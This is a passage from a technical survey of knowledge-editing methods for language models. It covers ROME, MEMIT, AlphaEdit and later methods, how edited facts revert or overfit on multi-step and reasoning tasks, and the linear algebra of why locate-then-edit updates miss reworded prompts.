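| Editor | Llama-3-8B: efficacy (%) | Llama-3-8B: recovery (%) | Llama-3-8B: preservation (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: efficacy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: recovery (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: preservation (%) |
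|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 95.8 | 50.9 | 89.0 | 100.0 | 49.6 | 86.9 |
| MEMIT | 79.2 | 55.0 | 85.7 | 95.8 | 57.7 | 85.9 |
| RECT | 70.8 | 48.7 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 56.9 | 85.1 |
| PRUNE | 87.5 | 18.7 | 69.6 | 79.2 | 51.4 | 76.5 |
| ROME | 83.3 | 13.4 | 68.5 | 70.8 | 33.2 | 66.9 |

ROME looks best on recovery, but it has the lowest preservation on both models. A low recovery score can be a sign of damage, because a chain also breaks when the model loses the fact that Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts. An edit with good locality can get a high recovery score, since changing only Harry's school would leave Gryffindor at Hogwarts, and ThinkEval would penalize the edit for that.

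Whether an edit should also change those other facts depends on its purpose. Someone removing private information would want to stop the model from inferring it from other facts, while someone recording Tim Cook's new job would want the model to keep his history at Apple.

The old answer also came back on direct questions, without any chain. In Llama-3-8B edited with AlphaEdit, it returned at 41% of the original rate on direct questions, 64% on three-step chains and 35% on five-step chains. The results for Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT fit better with the idea that the edit hides the old fact, since recovery rose from 10% on direct questions to 74% on five-step chains.

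ThinkEval shows that the edited model still contains enough information to deduce the old fact. It doesn't show that the model would deduce the fact on its own, because the test supplies the questions in the right order. A more direct test would ask the edited model one question, let it reason freely and record the step at which the old answer appears.

### Models trained to reason before answering

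Researchers have tested weight edits on at least three text-only models trained to reason before answering: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The DeepSeek model is a version of Llama that learned to reason from the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Only the experiment on that model appears to have examined how the written reasoning affected the edits. He, Song and colleagues (2025) first reported the experiment in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, and Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) reported it again in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*.

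The researchers made 100 edits from zsRE and 100 from a set of false facts about popular Wikidata entities. The model could write up to 1,024 tokens, and another language model judged the answers. The table shows success on the edit prompt, first with one edit at a time and then after all 100:

| Editor | zsRE, one edit (%) | zsRE, 100 edits (%) | Wikidata, one edit (%) | Wikidata, 100 edits (%) |
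|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ROME | 36 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| MEND | 36 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 | 46 | 31 | 33 |
| GRACE | 31 | 38 | 12 | 12 |
| IKE | 94 | 94 | 87 | 87 |

IKE's high scores make it unlikely that the token limit or the judge caused most of the failures. General damage to the model explains the collapse of ROME and MEND after 100 edits, since the models edited with them also scored zero on mathematics tests by then. But the model edited with AlphaEdit averaged 53.1% on those tests after 100 edits, almost the same as its 53.5% before editing, so general damage doesn't explain why more than half of its edits failed.

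He et al. conclude that weight editors do worse on reasoning models than on ordinary ones. On zsRE, AlphaEdit scored 69% with the ordinary model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 46% with the reasoning model. But on the Wikidata facts, it scored 31% with the ordinary model and 33% with the reasoning model. The comparison is also uneven, because the ordinary model received all the edits in each dataset, while the reasoning model received only 100.

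The published examples suggest that reasoning overturned some of these edits. One edit made Dagobert the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began with "Dagobert", wrote "Wait, no" and settled on Clovis I. He et al. present this as a conflict with older knowledge, but the father in the myth is Oedipus, not Clovis. Dagobert and Clovis were both Frankish kings, so the name Dagobert may have led the model to Clovis.

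Another example is closer to a true reversion, although the paper classifies it as hallucination. An edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called "Hornax". The model wrongly explained that Hornax is the Latin name for the constellation Hercules, then answered "Hercules", the star's real constellation. In a third case, the model lost track of a question about Kanye West's child and began to discuss a film character. The researchers don't count how often each kind of failure occurred, so these examples show only that reasoning can undo an edit.

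### When the reasoning rejects the edit

More detailed evidence comes from multimodal models, which take images as well as text. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made single edits to Vision-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes its reasoning before its answer. One edit relabelled a photograph of the central library at UNAM, Mexico's national university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. Tests with teacher forcing skip the reasoning, so they showed near-perfect success. When the model generated freely, it recognised the library, rejected the edit and gave the old answer.

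Huang and colleagues describe three kinds of failure:

- **Structural collapse:** The model no longer separates its reasoning from its answer in the required format. Fine-tuning, LoRA and WISE left no outputs in that format, and GRACE left 0.5%. With IKE, 85.5% were valid.
- **Cognitive dissonance:** The reasoning mentions the new fact but sides with the image.
- **Shallow internalization:** The edit works only on the original question. On Qwen2.5-VL, another multimodal model, GRACE fell from 91.2% to 0.2% when the question was reworded.

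To measure the second kind, they asked the original question with a different photograph of the same subject. An answer counted only if it was right and the judge found that the reasoning relied on the edit. In each cell, the first figure is for images compatible with the edit and the second for images that contradict it:

| Editor | LLaVA-1.5 (%) | Qwen2.5-VL (%) | Vision-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
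| Fine-tuning | 98.6 / 91.8 | 79.8 / 45.3 | 68.7 / 22.4 |
| LoRA | 90.3 / 85.1 | 92.4 / 86.9 | 73.4 / 43.2 |
| WISE | 89.2 / 75.8 | 49.7 / 24.6 | 35.8 / 7.2 |
| IKE | 99.7 / 92.3 | 23.7 / 6.1 | 57.2 / 10.8 |

LLaVA-1.5 does not write out its reasoning, and Huang and colleagues take its high scores as confirmation that models reject edits because they can reason against them. With IKE, however, Qwen2.5-VL followed the edit even less often than Vision-R1 did, which weakens this claim because they describe Qwen2.5-VL as having no built-in step-by-step reasoning either. Qwen2.5-VL may simply be better than LLaVA-1.5 at recognising what is in a picture.

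The scores for weight edits are also puzzling. None of the fine-tuned Vision-R1's outputs had the required format, but the judge still found that 68.7% of them contained reasoning that relied on the edit. The judge must have accepted reasoning written in some other form.

A contradicting image is also new evidence, much like a document in the prompt, and it is reasonable for a model to favor a clear photograph over a false label. A text-only model asked about Tim Cook has no picture of him at an Apple event, so it would have to produce the contrary evidence from its own memory. These tests don't measure whether it can.

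### Training a model to reason from the edit

One response is to teach the model to use an edit in its reasoning. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called CoT2Edit. A stronger language model writes worked examples that reason from a supplied fact to an answer, and the model being trained learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for correct answers and for following the required format. When a user asks a question, a search tool finds the most relevant edit and puts it in the prompt. Because the new facts are supplied in the prompt and not stored in the weights, one round of training can serve for many edits.

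On the MQuAKE questions that test whether an edit carries over to related facts, CoT2Edit scored 92.0% with Llama-3-8B, against 73.6% for AlphaEdit and 65.4% for IKE. The training matters as well as the search, since on CounterFact the same system succeeded on 55.1% of edits without training, 91.0% with imitation alone and 93.6% with both training stages. The MQuAKE result is less reliable because some of the worked examples came from MQuAKE's first 2,000 entries, and Fu and colleagues don't describe removing those entries from the test.

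A right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. *Reason-KE++* (2025) argues that training a model to imitate reasoning can teach it the format without rewarding correct logic. CoT2Edit's second stage rewards the final answer but doesn't check whether each step follows from the edit.

Huang and colleagues' CRANE also combines search with two stages of training, and its results separate reversion from other mistakes. On multi-step questions with a contradicting image, the trained model used the edited fact 96.9% of the time and fell back on the image only 1.7% of the time, but it got just 40.8% of the final answers right. In nearly all of its errors, therefore, the model used the new fact but failed to reach the right conclusion from it. Scoring only the final answers would have made the edits look much weaker than they were.

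Both methods keep the new fact in the prompt, and edits supplied in context can also damage a model's reasoning.

### Editing the pathways used in multi-step recall

The alternative is to edit other weights in the model as well as the layers that store the fact. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-2 Large answers single-step and multi-step questions. For multi-step questions, the model used extra components in its middle and later layers, and editing only the stored fact leaves those components unchanged.

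The MCircKE method first finds the components involved in answering a multi-step question. It runs a question, such as who is the head of state of the country where Fernando Santos is a citizen, alongside the same question about Lionel Messi. It estimates how much each connection inside the model contributes to the difference between the answers and keeps the few thousand that contribute most. It then trains small LoRA matrices on the edited fact, but only in the parts of the model that those connections involve.

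These are the shares of right answers on versions of MQuAKE. CaKE is an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on generated multi-step examples:

| Editor | GPT-2 XL: single-step (%) | GPT-2 XL: multi-step (%) | GPT-J: single-step (%) | GPT-J: multi-step (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: single-step (%) | Qwen2.5-7B: multi-step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 52.9 | 25.6 | 47.6 | 9.8 | 35.9 | 31.2 |
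| ROME | 61.5 | 12.5 | 52.5 | 23.2 | 85.8 | 39.0 |
| CaKE | 76.7 | 40.5 | 85.3 | 56.3 | 84.5 | 35.4 |
| MCircKE | 73.9 | 49.0 | 85.2 | 59.3 | 87.9 | 46.2 |

MCircKE had the best multi-step score on every model, but its lead over ROME shrank from 37 points on GPT-2 XL to 7 on Qwen2.5-7B, the most recent of the three. Which connections are trained seems to matter. In a separate test on GPT-2 Large, multi-step accuracy was 67.7% when training could change only the selected connections, 39.3% when it could change the whole model, and 15.1% when it could change only the same number of random connections.

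MCircKE's search for connections may give it an advantage on MQuAKE that it would lack in practice. The search chains together the facts supplied with each MQuAKE item, and the test questions depend on those same chains. Someone editing Tim Cook's employer wouldn't know in advance whether users will ask about the new employer's headquarters, founder or share price.

In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea at a finer scale by editing individual neurons that carry the intermediate answer, such as the sport in a question about where an athlete's sport originated. On multi-step questions, they report gains over PMET of 9.4% on GPT-J and 37.5% on Qwen3-8B.

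Neither paper describes a test in which the edited model wrote out a long chain of reasoning, where the old answer could return at any step. Zhao and colleagues define the "reasoning gap" as recalling the new fact but failing to use it, and they found signs that MCircKE helps with this. When the edit changed the first step of a question, the logit lens showed the new intermediate answer rising from a median rank of 1,072 to 34 at the final layer. But their accuracy scores don't distinguish wrong answers based on the old fact from other mistakes, so some of the gain could also come from the model returning to the old fact less often.

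## Why do edited models give the new answer to the wrong questions?

After the edit that changes Tim Cook's employer to Amazon, a model may also answer "Amazon" when asked where he studied. This happens because most editors train the model only to give the new answer to one prompt, and it can do that by saying "Amazon" whenever Cook's name comes up. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, call this problem editing overfit. They define it as the model becoming more likely to give the new answer to questions that mention or imply the edit's subject or relation but have a different right answer.

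An edited model can have this problem and still score well on the standard tests. The paraphrases are all questions about Cook's employer, so "Amazon" is always right, and the locality questions are about other people. Adding distracting sentences would barely lower the score, because the rest of the prompt hardly affects the answer. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, note that a method can score highly by recognising the subject and predicting the new answer, even if it ignores the relation completely.

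The paraphrase score can be misleading. When Zhang and colleagues had MEMIT compute its edits from several rewordings of each fact, the score went up, but the edited model did worse on every test of overfitting.

### Testing for overfitting

Their benchmark, EVOKE, has 1,489 false edits. Two of its six tasks are the usual tests of efficacy and paraphrases. The other four ask questions to which the new answer is wrong. One edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia:

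| Task | Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, different relation | The profession of Spike Hughes is | musician |
| Different subject, same relation | Max Mosley originates from | London |
| Multi-step | What famous food is associated with the city where Spike Hughes originates from? | cheesesteaks |
| New fact placed first | Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from | London |

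The main measures are the average probability of the new answer, the average probability of the right answer, and how often the right answer is more probable than the new one. The paper describes this last measure as the share of cases that overfit, but its formula gives the share that do not, so a higher score is better.

On the multi-step questions, unedited GPT-J gave the new answer a probability of just 0.27%, which makes sense because Philadelphia is not a food. ROME raised this to 41.03% and MEMIT to 25.80%. These are the results for all four tasks:

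| Task | Editor | Probability of new answer (%) | Probability of right answer (%) | Right answer more probable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject | None | 0.6 | 7.0 | 80.4 |
| Same subject | ROME | 54.2 | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Same subject | MEMIT | 33.5 | 2.9 | 17.7 |
| Different subject | None | 0.3 | 9.4 | 84.3 |
| Different subject | ROME | 2.5 | 8.4 | 79.6 |
| Different subject | MEMIT | 1.0 | 9.1 | 82.1 |
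| Multi-step | None | 0.3 | 5.2 | 94.2 |
| Multi-step | ROME | 41.0 | 18.0 | 34.9 |
| Multi-step | MEMIT | 25.8 | 18.5 | 50.5 |
| New fact first | None | 4.6 | 17.1 | 64.8 |
| New fact first | ROME | 26.1 | 12.6 | 32.6 |
| New fact first | MEMIT | 18.3 | 14.8 | 39.3 |

Editing harmed answers to other questions about the edited subject most. GPT-J could answer few of these questions even before editing, so Llama-2-7B better shows how much knowledge an edit can hide. Its average probability for the right answer fell from 42% to 15% with ROME and to 9% with MEMIT.

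Answers to questions about different subjects hardly changed, so ordinary locality tests miss the problem. They do catch it in fine-tuning, which raised the new answer's probability on those questions to 56%. Locate-then-edit methods can also change answers about subjects with similar keys. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which editing the producer of the iPad to Honda also changes the model's answer about who makes the iPhone.

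The multi-step results are more mixed. Both editors more than tripled the probability of the right answer, so the model made some use of the new fact. With ROME, the right answer was more probable than the old answer on 81% of the questions, but more probable than the new answer from the edit on only 35%. For GPT-J, overfitting was therefore a bigger obstacle on these questions than reversion. After one edit moved the Lebanese town of Bhamdoun to Portugal, the model named "Portugal" as the capital of the town's country, then mentioned Lisbon in the next sentence.

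Newer models have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues tested single edits to Llama-3-8B, using GPT-4 to remove questions whose answers the edit might reasonably change. On other questions about the same subject, the model ranked the right answer above the new one 93% of the time before editing, 29% after ROME edits and 17% after MEMIT edits. One edited model completed "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran EVOKE on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. After MEMIT edits, these models ranked the new answer above the right one on 70–75% of same-subject questions, compared with 2–6% before editing.

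### Why the edit ignores the relation

ROME and MEMIT change the vector at "Cook", which is the same in "Tim Cook works for" and "Tim Cook studied at" because it depends only on the text up to that point. Later layers have to extract the employer from it in one case and the university in the other. But the search for the new vector only rewards "Amazon" after the employment prompt. A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Tim Cook is a", but it does little to protect facts such as his education.

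Ye and colleagues describe this as a problem of too many solutions. The edit is satisfied perfectly by a model that outputs "Amazon" when asked about Cook's employer, but also by one that outputs it whenever Cook appears. The editor's other design choices determine which one it produces.

The search also continues long after the new answer has become the most likely one. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, compared the average probability that models give to edited facts with the probability that unedited models give to facts they already know:

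| Facts | GPT-2 XL (%) | Llama-2-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before editing | 39 | 52 | 49 |
| Edited with EMMET | 98 | 92 | 99 |
| Edited with MEMIT | 65 | 75 | 77 |
| Edited with AlphaEdit | 98 | 84 | 75 |

The paper's text gives 98–99% as the typical figure for AlphaEdit and EMMET, but only three of the nine combinations reach it. Still, every editor made models more confident in edited facts than in ordinary ones. This need not conflict with the finding by Hasegawa and colleagues that editing leaves models underconfident. If a model gives the new answer almost every time but assigns it a probability of 77%, it is underconfident, even though 77% is unusually high for a fact.

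A model could assign 99% probability to Cook's new employer and still correctly answer where he studied, so high confidence is not the same as overfitting. Gupta and colleagues did not test other questions about the edited subjects. But the same search produces both high confidence and overfitting, and a vector that pushes the model very strongly toward "Amazon" is more likely to override other facts about Cook.

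### Attention drift

Wang and colleagues looked for where in the model the wrong answer takes over. In GPT-J edited with ROME, some attention heads in the middle and upper layers gave much more weight to the edited subject just before the model answered. The researchers call this attention drift. On same-subject questions, the probability of the new answer correlated more strongly with the total change in attention (0.62) than with the size of the change to the subject's vector (0.31).

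Attention weights alone are weak evidence, as the studies of distracting text showed, so the researchers also ran the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. This cut the new answer's probability by 54% on one of their two kinds of question and by 90% on the other. Restoring only the attention from the last position to the subject's last token had almost as large an effect. Extra attention to the subject is therefore at least part of the cause.

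Their remedy adds a penalty to the search for the new vector, applied only to heads that give the subject more weight than any head in the same layer did before the edit. With ROME on Llama-3-8B, the right answer then beat the new one on 48% of same-subject questions, up from 29% but still far below the unedited model's 93%. Paraphrase success fell from 99.5% to 96.9%. The penalty may not be able to improve results much more, because some edits seem to need the extra attention to succeed at all.

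### Making an edit behave like a fact in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues start from the observation that models can usually use a new fact sensibly when it is in the prompt. Their method, Learn the Inference (LTI), trains the edit to imitate this:

1. The unedited model reads "Imagine that Tim Cook works for Amazon" followed by the edit prompt. LTI records the vector at "Cook" in a layer above the edit, and the probabilities of all possible next words.
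2. The editor searches for a new vector as usual, using the edit prompt without the added sentence.
3. The search still rewards "Amazon", but it also penalises differences from the recorded vector and the recorded probabilities.

The table shows how LTI changed GPT-J's results. In the first four rows, the score is how often the right answer beats the new one. For paraphrases, it is how often the new answer beats the old one.

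| Task | ROME, without → with LTI (%) | MEMIT, without → with LTI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject | 6.8 → 28.4 | 17.7 → 29.9 |
| Different subject | 79.6 → 81.9 | 82.1 → 82.8 |
| Multi-step | 34.9 → 69.8 | 50.5 → 61.4 |
| New fact first | 32.6 → 49.7 | 39.3 → 48.6 |
| Paraphrases | 99.3 → 96.3 | 95.2 → 91.0 |

The large gain on multi-step questions came entirely from making the new answer less likely. With ROME, the new answer's average probability fell from 41% to 11%, while the probability of the right answer stayed at about 17–18%. The old answer's probability rose from 3.7% to 6.4%, so reducing overfitting may have made it a little easier for the model to revert to the old answer.

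Removing the penalty on next-word probabilities eliminated LTI's advantage over plain ROME, while removing the penalty on the subject's vector only reduced it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how confident the edited model becomes.

Gupta and colleagues limit confidence more simply, by ending the search as soon as the new answer is the most probable next word after every random prefix. This lowered the average probability of edited facts to between 14% and 61%, and the edits lasted better. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 88% with early stopping and 73% without it, and paraphrase success was 82% compared with 63%.

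The step size of the search also matters. Most locate-then-edit methods use ROME's learning rate of 0.5 and its cap on the length of the vector. Ye and colleagues found that such large steps produce vectors well outside the model's normal range, even after the cap shortens them. When they lowered the rate to 0.01 and allowed up to 100 steps, MEMIT beat MEMIT with LTI on every measure they compared on Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues had found, using ROME on GPT-J, that their attention penalty balanced successful edits and side effects better than lower rates did. But they tried no rate below 0.05, so the two results are compatible.

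General remedies for overfitting helped less. Zhang and colleagues found that making many edits at once had little effect, and that limiting the weight changes in fine-tuning reduced overfitting only by making the edits less successful. Spreading MEMIT's update over more layers helped, but slightly lowered paraphrase success. Adding other facts about the same subject to the search also helped, although these facts closely resembled some of the test questions.

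Two later methods try to limit the edit to the right questions. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the damage to one vector carrying many facts about a subject. Its editor, DiKE, learns to split that vector into a part related to the edited fact and a part that holds everything else, then changes only the first. AlphaEdit's general sample of facts is too coarse to protect the other facts about an edited subject.

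In an example from *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model is edited to reflect the basketball player Luka Doncic's move to the Lakers, then answers "Lakers" when asked who he plays with, instead of naming a teammate. To prevent this, *REACT* uses a classifier to detect whether a prompt calls for the edit, and adjusts the model's internal vectors only if it does. The paper reports less overfitting on nearly all of EVOKE's measures, but the method depends on the classifier identifying the right prompts.

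### Does overfitting matter in a chat?

EVOKE compares the probabilities of answers that come straight after the prompt. A chatbot can work through the steps first, and the new answer then belongs in the reply as one of those steps. For example, it can write that Spike Hughes comes from Philadelphia before naming cheesesteaks.

Ye and colleagues asked edited models EVOKE's multi-step questions as ordinary user messages. A language model scored the reasoning from the new fact in each reply, and they converted the scores to a 0–100 scale. After editing with ROME, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 55, Mistral-7B 65 and Qwen3.5-9B 66, compared with 3–6 for the unedited models. Of Qwen's correct replies, 81% worked through the steps in order.

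About 57% of Qwen's replies got full marks and 24% got zero. The judge gave zero to replies that used the old fact, rejected the new one or were empty. In one reply that scored zero, a model edited with MEMIT stated the new fact, took it back and answered from the old one. Going back to the old fact may therefore account for many of the failures that remain once a model can reason freely.

In these chat tests, an edit can still distort other facts in a reply that looks successful. After an edit changed the original language of Lorca's play *Mariana Pineda* from Spanish to Tamil, Qwen correctly listed places where Tamil is an official language, but it also called the play a "Tamil epic poem". The tests did not include the simpler questions about other facts, such as where Tim Cook studied, so they don't show whether a chatbot would answer "Amazon".

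## Why do locate-then-edit updates fail on prompts they were not computed from?

A locate-then-edit update affects a new prompt only to the extent that the prompt's key resembles the key the editor used. For ROME, this follows from the edit formula. Changing the subject's name, for example from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", often alters the key so much that the prompt receives less than half of the edit. However, the formula covers only the edited layer, and later layers can strengthen or weaken the effect of its output.

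### The ROME update

ROME changes the second matrix of one MLP, the one that turns keys into values. Meng and colleagues give the edited matrix as:

W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where L = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

- W is the matrix before the edit, and W′ is the matrix after it.
- k* is the averaged key for the subject, such as "Tim Cook".
- v* is the new value, which leads the model to "Amazon". Wk* is the old value, which leads it to "Apple".
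- C records how the layer's keys are usually distributed, estimated from Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so aᵀb is the dot product of a and b, a single number.
- L is the difference between the new and old values, scaled so that k* receives exactly the new value.

The formula comes from two requirements. The edited matrix must turn k* into v*, and it must change the values of other keys as little as possible, measured by total squared error. Let the columns of K be the other keys and the columns of V their values, so that C = KKᵀ. Meng and colleagues assume that the original matrix already fits these pairs as well as any matrix can, which means that WC = VKᵀ. The rest takes four steps:

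1. Minimising the squared error while requiring W′k* = v* gives W′C = VKᵀ + L(k*)ᵀ, where L is still unknown.
2. Subtracting WC = VKᵀ leaves (W′ − W)C = L(k*)ᵀ.
3. Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.
4. Putting this into W′k* = v* and solving for L gives the expression above.

### What a new prompt receives

Suppose another prompt produces the key k. Multiplying the edited matrix by k gives:

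W′k = Wk + r(v* − Wk*), where r = ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the whitened similarity between k and k*, and the denominator is the whitened similarity of k* with itself. For every prompt, the edit adds the same vector, the difference between the new and old values, multiplied by r, to the layer's output. For k* itself, r is 1 and the layer outputs exactly v*. If r is 0, the edit doesn't change the output, and if r is negative, it pushes the model away from the new answer.

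A simple example shows how this can undo an edit. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Suppose "Apple" leads "Amazon" by 2 logits before the edit, and the full edit adds 5 logits to "Amazon" relative to "Apple". If the later layers pass the change on in proportion, which is called a linear readout, "Amazon" ends up ahead by 5r − 2:

| r | Logits added for "Amazon" | Result |
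|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | "Amazon" leads by 3 |
| 0.4 | 2 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 1 | "Apple" leads by 1 |

A lead of 3 logits makes "Amazon" about 20 times as probable as "Apple", so this edit would easily pass a test on its own prompt. It would still fail on any prompt with r below 0.4.

The break-even point rises with Apple's original lead and falls with the strength of the edit. If a sentence about iPhones raises that lead to 3 logits, r has to exceed 0.6, even if the sentence leaves the key unchanged. Without that sentence, an edit that adds 10 logits breaks even at 0.2.

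Words after the subject's name cannot change r, because the model has already computed the key when it reaches them. A reversed prompt such as "The CEO of Apple is" doesn't contain Tim Cook's name, so it has no key for the edit to match.

MEMIT works in much the same way. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of MEMIT's formula in which the result for a single edit at one layer differs from ROME's only in having a denominator larger by 1. With this larger denominator, even the edit's own key receives slightly less than the full change, because MEMIT does not require an exact match.

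### Why two similar keys can have a low whitened similarity

C⁻¹ is meant to protect other facts. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that C measures how heavily the stored keys use each direction. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks components along heavily used directions and enlarges those along rarely used ones, so the edit acts mainly where it will disturb few other facts.

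As a result, a small difference in a rarely used direction can stop an edit from working. Suppose keys have just two entries, the first usually around 10 in size and the second around 1. C then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let k* be (10, 1) and k be (10, −1). The two vectors point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. But C⁻¹k* is (0.1, 1), and its dot product with k is 1 − 1 = 0, so r is 0 and the edit has no effect on k.

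Liu and colleagues looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using edits that change several facts about one subject at once. The subject's keys in statements, questions and instructions had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. Even so, switching from a statement to another format shifted the edit's contribution to the layer's output by 26.1 on average. When they replaced C with the identity matrix, which removes the whitening, the shift fell to 17.4.

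Their measurements are more convincing than their proof. The proof assumes that the change in the key has almost no whitened similarity to the edited keys, but then r would stay close to 1 and the output would hardly shift. They also compare the shift with how much random noise can be added to the new value before the model's accuracy drops below about 90%. This limit was 23.3 for joint edits, just under the measured shift, and 92.9 for single edits. However, a fall in r moves a ROME edit's output straight back toward the old value, while random noise mostly points in irrelevant directions. An edit may fail well within the limit, so the limit of 92.9 is weak evidence that single edits are safe.

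### Keys must be both close and far apart

Yan and colleagues use the same formula to argue that a model's internal vectors make unreliable keys. In their account, an MLP blends the values stored under many keys rather than looking up one exact entry, as a database would. "Slovenia" and "Republic of Slovenia" can therefore each lead to "Europe" through partly different associations. An edit that places "Slovenia" in Antarctica adds one more association to the blend and leaves the others in place.

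For k* itself, the edit does replace the old value at that layer, because the added vector includes −Wk*, which cancels it completely. Another prompt that would have produced the same old value now produces a mixture, which at r = 0.4 is 60% old value and 40% new. A prompt such as "Republic of Slovenia" may also lead the model to "Europe" through a different value, which the edit was not computed to cancel.

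From this account, Yan and colleagues derive two conditions:

- **Robustness:** Every key for the edited subject, however someone names it, must have a whitened similarity to k* above some minimum.
- **Specificity:** Every key for anything else must have a whitened similarity to k* below some maximum.

The minimum depends on how far the old answer leads and how large a lead the new answer needs, while the maximum depends on how easily the new answer could overtake the right answer to another question. Both limits fall as the new value gets larger, so strengthening the edit alone can't satisfy both conditions. In the Tim Cook example, raising the full effect from 5 to 10 logits would make the edit work on a reworded prompt with r = 0.3. It would also change the answer to a prompt about a colleague if that prompt had r = 0.3 and its right answer led by 2 logits. Yan and colleagues found that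 ROME's new values were much larger than the old ones in Llama-2-7B.

*TANSAR* (2026) points out that this tension exists in any linear memory of this kind, not only in language models. Similar keys allow the memory to recognise a paraphrase, but they also cause interference between different facts.

Separating the keys more sharply can therefore make rewording a bigger problem. *ALOE* (2026) describes an editor that learns an "address" for each edit from the whole request, not just the subject. In a test against other relations of the same subject, a matching address scored higher than a non-matching one 99.8% of the time, compared with 64% for the model's raw vectors. But the gate that switches the edit on averaged only 0.057 on rephrased requests, compared with 0.860 on the originals, so most rephrasings did not trigger the edit.

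### How far keys move in practice

Yan and colleagues measured keys in layer 5 of Llama-2-7B for 100 CounterFact facts. They changed the prompts in three ways:

- **Reworded subject:** GPT-4o mini wrote ten other names for the subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia".
- **Shuffled subject:** They put the tokens of the name in a random order, so that "Sloven" + "ia" became "ia" + "Sloven".
- **Long context:** They put 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text before the prompt.

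They divided each whitened similarity by the subject's similarity with itself, so the results are on the same scale as r. Rewording or shuffling the subject generally lowered the similarity from 1 to below 0.4, and sometimes made it as low as that of randomly chosen keys. After the long context, the similarity ranged from 0.2 to 0.9.

In a plot of the keys for "Slovenia" and other names for the country, some names' keys are close to the original and others are far away. An average over reworded subjects could therefore hide that an edit works almost every time with some names and almost never with others.

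### When different subjects share a key

To look for violations of specificity, Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for unrelated passages whose keys were close to those of CounterFact subjects. For each subject, they kept the ten closest passages that did not contain it. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", presumably the start of Kobe Bryant's name. For the BMW Z3, it was a passage about a motor rally that ended in "The Toyota Celica".

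These matches show that collisions exist, but not how common or harmful they are. The search kept only the ten worst cases from a very large sample. The scores, such as 3,898.8 for the Jordan passage, are also raw similarities, not divided by the edited subject's similarity to itself as the scores for reworded subjects were. Without that value for Jordan, we can't tell whether an edit would pass on 90% of its effect to "Kobe" or 5%.

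In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) were less selective and calculated the same ratio r for every pair among 128 CounterFact subjects in 11 models. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some larger ones. Overlap was generally weaker in larger models of the same family.

Some pairs overlapped almost completely. In layer 0, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a ratio above 0.95 in four models, and it reached 1.00 in GPT-J. An edit to Mayakovsky's native language in that layer would change Bukovsky's too. Hu and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the model stores related facts together, but a simpler explanation is that the two surnames end alike. In layer 0 the model has processed little beyond the current token, so names with the same last token would have similar keys. This explanation also fits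 Hu and colleagues' other example, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". The overlap in layer 0 is therefore weak evidence about the middle layers, where ROME and MEMIT make their edits.

Even small overlaps can matter after many edits, because each edit adds its own r(v* − Wk*) to every other fact. Suppose 1,000 edits each pass on 1% of their effect to an unrelated fact. The changes would add up to ten full edits if they all pointed in the same direction, but only about a third of one edit if their directions were unrelated, because they would mostly cancel. Hu and colleagues argue that this build-up is the fundamental reason why long series of edits fail.

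Liu and colleagues are more optimistic about collisions. They found that the keys of different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04, and concluded that editors don't need C to protect other subjects. Hu and colleagues found this separation in two Llama-3 models only after whitening the keys, but they looked at the last layer. An average near zero also doesn't rule out a few severe collisions like those in the Wikipedia search.

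### How often the edits fail

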